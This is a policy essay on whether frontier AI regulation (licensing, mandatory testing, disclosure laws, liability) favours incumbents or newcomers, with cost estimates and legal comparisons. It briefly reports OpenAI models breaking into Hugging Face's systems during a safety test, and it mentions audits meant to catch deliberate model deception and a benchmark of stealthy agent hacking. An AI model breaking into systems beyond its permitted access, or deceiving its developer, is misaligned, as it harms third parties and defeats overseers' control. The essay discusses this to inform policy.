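David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him explaining, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks added that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that companies are building for their own use.

Most of those custom models would fall outside a rule limited to companies at or near the frontier, unless the law treated a modified frontier model as a new one. Sacks's objection therefore depends heavily on how Congress defines a new model. VandeHei and Allen note another reply, that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and alter. But this reply supports Sacks's case about competition, because covering small models would extend the fixed costs to the firms least able to pay them.

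A long delay or a one-in-three chance of refusal is probably more likely to deter well-funded labs near the frontier than the fixed cost Sacks points to.

Sacks had raised a different objection in September, that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Amodei answers that only a law can make everyone comply. This is reasonable, since a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, but it doesn't show that the law has to include a veto on new entrants.

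Other company leaders have supported slower development without supporting the whole plan. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed Amodei's first call. On the day of the November plan, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on superintelligence, but Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's specific proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

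Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Dreamforce conference that “we don’t need any new laws” (Stanciuc, 2026). Huang also has a financial interest, because Nvidia sells chips to nearly every lab and a limit on computing would directly reduce its sales.

Some critics want regulation but distrust the companies proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which the independent monitoring in Amodei's September essay lacked. The November plan addresses this by giving the government power to block models, which makes the plan more credible as a safety measure but also more dangerous as a barrier to entry.

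The industry has also spent heavily to prevent regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. If frontier licensing were a simple case of Stigler's theory, established companies would be paying to get it, but many have been paying to avoid rules. A particular company could still oppose a patchwork of state laws and want a federal licence that kept out newcomers.

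Companies' positions also change. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI was an incumbent both times, so its market position alone can't explain the change.

Anthropic's behaviour gives mixed evidence about its motives. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved staff to safety and security, both of which put it at a disadvantage in a close race. But its self-imposed wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors is only 14 days, while Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up about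 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the restraint to cost much, although a single morning's price could have moved for other reasons.

### A firm's motive and a rule's effect

An agency writing a licensing rule has to estimate what would happen with and without the rule. It doesn't have to settle what Amodei or Sacks really wants. The economist Bruce Yandle made a similar point in 1983 about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day, but the effect on drinkers was the same whichever group had lobbied harder.

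Motive does matter when an agency relies on a company for its facts. Amodei admits that AI companies understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside their models, and the government is unlikely to understand more. A new licensing agency would probably borrow staff, tests and safety standards from the leading labs. Those standards could fit the incumbents' methods and fail an equally safe lab that used different ones, even if everyone involved was sincere. The agency could check for this by asking neolabs and open-weight developers to try the draft tests on their own models before the rule took effect.

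Each part of Amodei's plan would then get its own score. If the waiting period slowed the leader and let others catch up, the added competition would count in its favour, even though an incumbent proposed it. If the power to block training made investors abandon two labs that would otherwise have reached the frontier, the lost surplus would count against that power, even if the officials using it cared only about safety.

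## Who can afford mandatory safety testing?

Any company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay to test the resulting model. Thorough tests probably cost a few million dollars, while the training run costs well over $100 million. A startup with $10 million would spend a third of it on the same tests, and most university labs couldn't pay for them. Well-funded newcomers can pay for testing but may have to wait for it, because few people are qualified to do it.

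### What the money pays for

A testing mandate creates five main expenses. The developer needs computing time to run the tests, and staff to choose them and interpret the results. It may also have to hire outside evaluators and set up secure access for them to prevent theft of the model. Whenever it changes the model, it has to repeat at least some of this work.

Staff are probably the largest expense. The think tank IFP drew up a budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The budget allowed about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and set computing costs at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads.

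Most of these costs don't depend on how many customers a developer has. Building a set of tests is a one-off cost, and running them is a cost per model. IFP expects good tests to last for many years, which favours companies that release many models. If a set of tests costs $3 million to build and lasts three years, a company that releases five models a year pays $200,000 per model, while a startup that releases one a year pays $1 million. If the tests stay useful for only a year, both figures triple. One year may be a more realistic lifespan for cyber tests, because Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that many frontier models already score highly on the routine ones.

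Repeat tests cost the most for developers that update often. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. If a developer released an update every month and had to run the full set of tests each time, it would pay for twelve rounds a year. A rule could limit this cost by requiring full tests only after a major change.

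Monitoring and investigation do take more work when a model does more. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, during a safety test. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly to have another OpenAI model read the records of about 1,200 agents. OpenAI supplied the credits free. An investigator would have far less to read at a startup running a few dozen agents.

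### The price of a test

Agent benchmarks, which test models on multi-step tasks, have the best-documented costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 per model. PaperBench, which tests a model's ability to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per run.

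A single run isn't enough for a safety test. If a model manages a dangerous task in one attempt out of eight, a tester who tries once will usually miss it. Eight runs would raise the bill to $36,000 for the nine benchmarks and $76,000 for PaperBench. The software that connects the model to its tools also affects the cost. In one comparison, the choice of software changed the cost of identical tasks by a factor of 33.

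Testers have found ways to cut the cost of simple question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold while ranking models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the largest reduction is only two- to threefold. Regulators should be careful with these shortcuts, because a test that ranks models correctly may still fail to show whether the top-ranked model is dangerous.

Cyber tests range from almost free to very expensive. *StealthBench* (2026), which measures how stealthily AI agents carry out hacking tasks, cost $345 for 771 runs across eight models. By contrast, a customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that information about a single such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid against other buyers.

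Published prices for biological tests are scarce. A written exam costs little to run, but its questions and answers may be too dangerous to circulate widely, and securing them adds to the cost. Studies that compare people working with and without a model's help, or AI with human experts, cost more because the participants must be paid. For one set of research tasks, METR collected 71 attempts by experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, those attempts would cost up to about $114,000.

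Audits vary mainly in length. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluation organisations, propose four levels of audit. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and relies largely on what the company provides. The next takes at least several months and includes staff interviews and deeper access to the model. The top two, which are designed to catch deliberate deception, are not yet feasible.

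The table adds these up for one model in one year. The quantities are illustrative, and the staff costs use IFP's figure of $350,000.

| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks | eight runs each | $36,000 |
| PaperBench | eight runs | $76,000 |
| Hard cyber test | five unpublished flaws at $75,000 | $375,000 |
| Comparison with human experts | 568 hours at $200 | $114,000 |
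| Biological study | 100 people for 40 hours at $50, plus as much again for a laboratory | $400,000 |
| Outside audit | six people for three months | $525,000 |
| In-house test team | five people for a year | $1,750,000 |
| Secure access | a round guess | $250,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $3.5 million** |

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives a similar estimate of perhaps millions of dollars a year for thorough and timely evaluation. The cost could easily be double that, since frontier labs pay much more than the government does.

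| Budget | Size | What $3.5 million would take |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.07% |
| Discovery Loop's funding | $1.2 billion | 0.3% |
| A training run of 10^26 operations | $140 million | 2.5% |
| A small startup | $10 million | 35% |
| A university lab with one large grant | $600,000 | nearly six times the grant |

As with licensing, the delay could cost a well-funded startup more than the tests. At $10 million a month, the figure used in the licensing example, the delay from a six-week audit would cost it about $14 million, four times the bill for testing. Testing during training would shorten the wait. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, wants earlier testing for safety, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release.

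### Models with open weights

An open-weight developer has to test more versions of its model, because a test of the published version shows little about what a determined user could do after retraining it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and tested that copy. Brundage and colleagues cite the outside review of this work as a promising recent example of third-party assessment.

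The cost depends on how much money the tester expects an attacker to have. Suppose a tester makes four modified versions and runs each through the agent benchmarks and PaperBench. If retraining costs $50,000 a version, the extra work costs about $650,000. If it costs $1 million a version, the total is $4.4 million, more than the entire earlier budget. Amazon could easily pay that, but a small open-weight developer might keep its model closed instead.

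Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so people may keep using a faulty version with tools that didn't exist when it was tested. This is a good reason to require longer tests before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the federal government's voluntary testing framework doesn't restrict open models once they are out.

Open weights make outside testing easier. Testers don't need the developer's permission, and nobody can cap their usage or cut off their access. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat a test to check the result, which is rarely possible with a closed model.

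### Developers, auditors or officials

Letting developers test their own models is the quickest arrangement because there is no queue, and no outsider handles the weights. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose lenient tests. Small labs would find it hard to staff, since the five-person team in the table would be more than a tenth of Discovery Loop's employees.

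The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outside assessments that review how a developer ran its own tests from those in which outsiders apply their own methods. Reviewing existing tests should be cheaper, but the developer must have run them first. A startup with no test team might prefer a rule that let it buy all its testing from an outsider.

US states are moving towards private auditors. Illinois became the first to require annual outside audits when its governor signed a law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Many of the law's duties begin in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The audits apply only to large developers. WSGR Data Advisor gives the thresholds as 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so a lab with no sales would be exempt.

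California has started by regulating evaluators, with two laws signed in September. One sets standards for verification organisations and the other creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*). The Massachusetts Senate has passed a measure requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but it is stuck in negotiations with the House and will lapse on 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

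Private auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients are reluctant to upset them, as the collapse of Enron showed in accounting. AI auditors could hardly avoid this problem, because there are only about five leading labs to audit. A startup that needs a single audit also has to worry that auditors will give priority to companies that return several times a year. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors have much less money than developers and may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. Auditors could turn down a lab with an unfamiliar method for the same reason.

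Government testers don't need the developers' business and can use classified information, but they are short of money. IFP estimates that CAISI has about $15 million a year and would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. A bill that the House science committee advanced in June would authorise $20 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million, then withdrew it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release, gets a larger share of its government's budget. IFP calculates that the same share of the US budget would give CAISI $850 million.

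Government testing also works badly for newcomers who can't find out the rules. An executive order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials finished the details in August but have not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A White House official told Curi (2026), for *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that AI companies understand what the framework requires. That may be true of companies that talk to the White House regularly, but a new lab can't look up the requirements.

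Taking part may not make the government more predictable either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the model off the market in June, and that the results had little influence on the decision.

### Too few testers

Outside testers already struggle to keep up, and for most of them the work is still voluntary. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several may have to share one connection to the model, with capped usage. Because companies grant this access as a favour, a former METR researcher said, testers "have to stay on their good side". A mandate guaranteeing access for a minimum period would strengthen testers' position but also lengthen the developer's wait.

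A mandate would increase demand for evaluators much faster than universities and companies can train them. Suppose two government teams each need six weeks per model, so they can test about 17 a year between them, and developers submit 20. The backlog grows by three models a year, and after two years a new submission waits four months before testing starts. If officials test the most capable models first, which would be sensible for safety, the incumbents' models are tested before those of other developers.

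Rules on conflicts of interest would make the shortage worse. The field is small, and some White House officials and AI executives think its best-known groups are too close to the leading labs. METR says it takes no funding from the labs, but an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR, and a lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to someone who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods between jobs at labs and at auditors. That would make audits more credible but exclude many of the people who know how to do them.

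Early access to a model matters to customers as well as testers. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a general release only on 8 July. That gave the partners a twelve-day head start. In that time, a larger security software company with access could find and fix flaws in customers' systems before a startup without access could. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the government has no public criteria for choosing the partners, and proposes that a standards agency publish some.

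### Universities as evaluators

Academic labs could gain from a testing mandate because they have the skills that auditors lack. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students, postdocs and professors as part-time auditors, which would also earn them extra income. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to check the government's assessments of frontier models. Both centres already do secure work for the Defense Department, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

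Those two are unusual. An ordinary university lab has no secure facility and can't afford the tests by itself. Hugging Face estimates that a publishable comparison of six models on PaperBench costs more than $150,000, which is more than a quarter of the $600,000 grant in the table. Academics will benefit from a mandate if developers or the government pay them to test, but they could be worse off if auditing firms hire away their students instead.

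### The EU's code of practice

The EU already asks for outside testing. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Signatories test these models themselves and bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

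Under the code, a developer that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator can go ahead without one, but it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. This protects a small lab that no auditor has time for, but it also gives a careless developer a reason not to search very hard. Small and medium-sized firms can ask the EU's AI Office for help with the testing, though they have the same basic duty as everyone else.

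In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the California and New York laws only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. A developer selling in both Europe and the United States would therefore need more tests for Europe.

The EU's threshold is also a tenth of the American one, so it reaches developers some way behind the frontier. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips in about two months. If each chip did the work of two to five H100s, the run used between 1.7 and 4.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well short of Illinois's. On the same rough assumptions, a run that just reaches 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and $3.5 million of tests would add a quarter to that cost.

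## Do disclosure rules burden small developers?

US disclosure laws cost small frontier developers very little, because the expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's duties apply to much smaller developers. In both the US and the EU, the information a developer has to reveal could matter more than the time it spends on paperwork.

### California's SB 53

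California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

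Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Developers commonly publish most of this already in a "model card", which the law accepts.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. This is a plan for assessing and reducing the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The plan must cover ten topics, such as how the company uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law doesn't require a particular level of safety, but a company may have to pay a penalty if it breaks its own plan.

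Only large developers face these penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that never published its report would break the law, but SB 53 contains no civil penalty for that. (Its safety staff could still sue if it punished them for reporting a danger.)

### New York's amended RAISE Act

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's two thresholds and most of its duties. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

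| Duty | Who has it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic report on each new model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Yes | Not in this law |
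| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large only | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every quarter | Large only | Yes | Yes |
| File an ownership statement and pay a fee | Large only | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | Large only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

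The amendments to New York's frontier AI law helped well-funded startups. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. A single training run of 10^26 operations, costing roughly $140 million, would have put Discovery Loop over both limits before it sold anything. Under the final version, the lab would have only the basic duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

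PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta had opposed the original bill as unworkable for small developers. Its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it covered only the largest companies, those spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. But a lab with 43 employees can now spend that much, so the complaint had some merit.

Lawmakers also dropped an annual audit, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and a clause covering models trained on a frontier model's output. That clause could have applied to followers such as MiniMax, which Anthropic says trained on Claude's answers. New York's Department of Financial Services can still add reporting requirements without a new law.

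The Illinois law that requires annual audits is based on those of California and New York, according to KPMG (2026).

### Startups, open-weight developers and universities

A startup that trains below 10^26 operations has no duties under the California and New York laws. Above that level, a startup without much revenue has only the basic duties, unless a company with high revenue controls it, because the laws count that company's revenue too. The law firm Steptoe warns that they could also count the revenue of major investors. An ordinary minority investor probably doesn't have control, but a lab that Google controlled would count as large even if it had no revenue of its own.

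Neither state gives open-weight developers special treatment. Amazon would have the full set of duties if it used more than 10^26 operations to train Ergo. Mistral's Large 4 probably falls below that threshold.

Universities could be worse off than startups. A big private university takes in far more than $500 million a year, so if it trained a frontier model in California, it would count as a large frontier developer. It would have to write a safety framework and could face penalties, because SB 53 has no academic exemption. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a research partnership between public and private institutions. For now this hardly matters, because no university is close to training a frontier model.

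The rules are less clear for a lab that retrains someone else's frontier model. Both laws count the computing power used for the original training run as well as for later changes, so even a model from a small fine-tuning project might be a "frontier model". But they define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". That wording probably protects an academic who downloads a large open-weight model and alters it with little computing power.

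### The EU's documentation duties

The EU's AI Act covers many more developers. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had four main duties:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask for
- give firms that build on the model the information they need to use it properly
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

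The EU requires developers to disclose technical documentation to regulators and to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include information that California's public reports don't require. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's reports with the EU's system of disclosure to regulators, which is accurate for the technical documentation but not for the training-data summary.

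The European Commission uses 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. On the same assumptions as before, a run of that size costs about $140,000, which some university labs could afford. The Act has no revenue threshold for these duties either. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a startup with no sales could be fined up to €15 million.

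Models built solely for scientific research are exempt. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". Large 4 probably falls under the Act's presumption of systemic risk because of the computing used to train it, so Mistral would have all four duties even if its licence qualified as open source.

### The cost of the paperwork

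There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The closest federal estimate is about 333 hours per company, for the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 reporting rule. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, or about $175 an hour, that would cost each company about $58,000.

A similar rough calculation for the state laws gives a cost of about $75,000 for a small frontier developer, assuming it spends 40 hours on its model report, 100 hours on an incident procedure and staff notices, and $50,000 on lawyers. A developer that has crossed the computing threshold has probably spent around $140 million on training, so complying adds about 0.05%.

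Complying with the full duties might cost $2 million a year, covering four employees and $600,000 of legal work. That is 0.4% of sales for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue. Adding $3.5 million for the tests that a serious framework would describe raises the share to 1.1%, compared with about 0.01% for OpenAI.

The extra cost is smaller still for the leading developers, because most of them were publishing safety frameworks before California required it. A company that reaches $500 million in revenue without a framework has to write one, though it can borrow ideas from those that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published.

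### Evidence from the first year

There is little evidence yet on compliance. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027, and it will contain only anonymised totals. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) declared that SB 53 and the state's other technology laws prove that regulation is compatible with innovation, and noted that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. Many of those companies were there before SB 53, and most have never trained a frontier model, so the count provides almost no evidence about the law's effect on entry.

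The law costs so little partly because its scope is narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most kinds require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the remaining kind involves a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the narrower scope a mistake. A broader definition would give officials more incidents to learn from, but it would also create more work for startups, because every frontier developer must report incidents.

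California may go much further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November for state safety standards that "all AI companies must follow", independent testing throughout development, and a power to order dangerous models shut down. If the standards did apply to every company, small developers would lose the protection of the revenue threshold and face the testing costs described earlier. These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, also treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to settle.

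### Trade secrets

Revealing a valuable method could cost a lab far more than $75,000. Suppose a startup finds a way to train models with 30% less computing power, which saves it $42 million on a $140 million training run. If the method leaked to OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, OpenAI could save up to $1.5 billion a year, and the startup would lose its only advantage.

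A law that forced every developer to publish technical details would probably narrow the gap between leading AI developers and their followers on average, because leaders have more secrets to lose and followers benefit when those secrets leak. It would be hardest on a lab like Flapping Airplanes, which has few chips to compete with if rivals copy its method.

The state laws don't require developers to publish their training methods, their model's design or their data. Developers can also remove trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the state confidentially. The basic report that small developers publish contains almost nothing worth hiding, so it is mostly large companies that have to decide what to redact.

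The training data summary that the EU requires developers to publish is more revealing. Rivals could use it to find good data, and publishers could use it to identify developers to sue. A startup would be less able than Google to pay for such a lawsuit.

Open-weight developers have already made the design of their models public, but they may still lack records a regulator wants, such as a list of the training data, which the weights don't show. If nobody kept that list during training, the developer has to reconstruct it afterwards, which can be slow for a small team that collected data from many places.

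Open-weight developers also see little of what happens after release. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, more than any developer could monitor. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so an open-weight developer doesn't have to look for incidents in copies that other people run. This keeps its costs down, but officials will hear less about open models than about closed ones.

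### Can forced openness backfire?

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model to show how a law requiring much more openness could leave society worse off even while helping newcomers. They revised the model in November 2026.

The economic model has two periods and three firms. An established developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools it gives to firms that build on its AI model. A second firm, the deployer, adapts the AI model into a consumer product. In the second period, a new developer arrives with a competing AI model, and the deployer can switch to it.

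Openness makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, which encourages deployers to use it. But some of what the developer publishes also makes the newcomer's model easier to adapt. Experience, by contrast, discourages switching, because the more a deployer uses the first model, the better it gets at adapting that particular model.

The established developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns from experience:

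- If learning is weak, the developer expects to lose the deployer anyway. It is fully open and charges a high fee while it can.
- If learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but holds back information, so that switching is harder.
- If learning is stronger still, it charges a low fee and is fairly open. The deployer uses the model heavily, gains experience and stays.

Now suppose a law requires full openness. A developer using the low-fee strategy can no longer keep the deployer, because the newcomer's model has become too easy to adopt. With no reason to keep its fee low, the developer raises it. The deployer then invests less in its product during the first period, despite the extra information. If the lower investment costs society $300 million and easier adaptation of the newcomer's model later brings a gain of $200 million, the law causes a net loss of $100 million. Xu and colleagues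 call this an "openness trap".

In the trap, the newcomer wins the customer but total welfare falls. An agency that counted new entrants would call the rule a success, but it would not if it estimated surplus, as Circular A-4 requires. The trap can disappear if the deployer can carry its experience over to a new model. Software that makes it easy to swap one AI model for another would therefore weaken the case against openness mandates.

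The economic model is weak evidence about safety disclosures. Xu and colleagues chose full openness as an extreme to make the effect clear, and they use "openness" to mean information that helps other firms adapt an AI model. A safety framework or an incident report does little to help a deployer switch. The EU's duty to inform firms that build on an AI model is closer, but still far from full openness. The economic model also leaves out the value of preventing a catastrophe and contains no data on how real developers set their fees.

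### Does a patchwork of state laws crush startups?

Many critics say that conflicting state laws hurt startups most. A January 2026 commentary in Fortune counted at least 145 AI-related laws that states had passed the previous year, and described a three-person team facing the same duties as a company of a thousand. ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology firms, told Congress that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting laws. A third said they would cut back their use of AI if faced with rules like Colorado's and California's.

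Using these figures against SB 53 or the RAISE Act confuses two kinds of law. The complaint may well be right about the laws behind the figures, since Fortune's examples are rules on hiring software, privacy and self-driving vehicles, which can apply to very small firms. But a three-person team building a hiring tool doesn't train models with 10^26 operations, so it falls below the frontier laws' thresholds, which ACT's letter never mentions.

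The frontier laws are also similar enough for one set of procedures to satisfy most of them. A startup that can report an incident within 72 hours for New York will meet California's 15-day limit too. California bars cities from adding their own frontier laws. It also lets developers satisfy its incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved one. Even if all 50 states passed similar laws and each cost a startup $20,000 a year, the total would be $1 million a year, or 0.7% of the cost of a frontier training run.

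Small firms may be hurt more by rules that make developers delay or withhold models than by disclosure rules. GovAI has found that frontier companies sometimes release models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. ACT, a trade group, estimates from its own survey that regulatory delays there cost each small firm $109,000 to $375,000 a year. The estimate covers European regulation in general, not just documentation duties.

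Attempts to override the state laws have so far failed. The most ambitious was a bipartisan House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). For those four companies, the national rule would have been more demanding than California's.

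Disclosure has support across the political spectrum. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. If that standard replaced the state laws and had no revenue threshold, startups would have one law to follow instead of several, but they would have to do far more to comply.

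## Does liability favour small developers or large ones?

Liability on its own favours small developers, partly because it costs little until someone is harmed and partly because a firm can't pay out more than it owns. If the law also requires insurance or proof of funds, large developers have the advantage. Customers can also tip the balance towards large developers, since many want a supplier that could afford to compensate them.

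Under a pure liability rule, a new lab needs no approval and doesn't have to run any particular test. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers over defective AI products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* points out that the bill doesn't prescribe steps for developing a model. A sensible startup would still spend money on safety and legal advice, but it could decide how much.

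### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

A firm is "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay the full damages that a court might award against it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm treats any claim larger than its assets as a claim for exactly what it owns. Its expected payment is therefore:

expected payment = chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

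Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm.

| Firm's assets | Expected harm per year | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million | $50,000 |
| $1.2 billion | $10 million | $1.2 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million |

All three firms impose the same risk on the public, but the smallest expects to pay for only 0.5% of it. That gives it a cost advantage of $9.95 million a year over the largest firm. It hasn't earned this advantage by being more efficient, because the victims bear the rest of the cost. (An agency comparing net benefits would have to set that harm against whatever buyers gain from the extra competitor.)

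The smallest firm also has the weakest reason to be careful. If spending $1 million a year on security would halve the risk, the public would gain $5 million. The largest firm would spend the money because it would save $5 million in expected payments, but the smallest would not, because it would save only $25,000.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, where a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, than under strict liability, where it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. For a lab with $1.2 billion, like Discovery Loop, the $1 million security measure would cut expected payments by only $600,000 under strict liability, less than it costs. Under negligence, if courts accepted the measure as reasonable care, it would eliminate all $1.2 million in expected payments, so the lab would buy it. The firm with $50 million wouldn't buy it under either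 rule.

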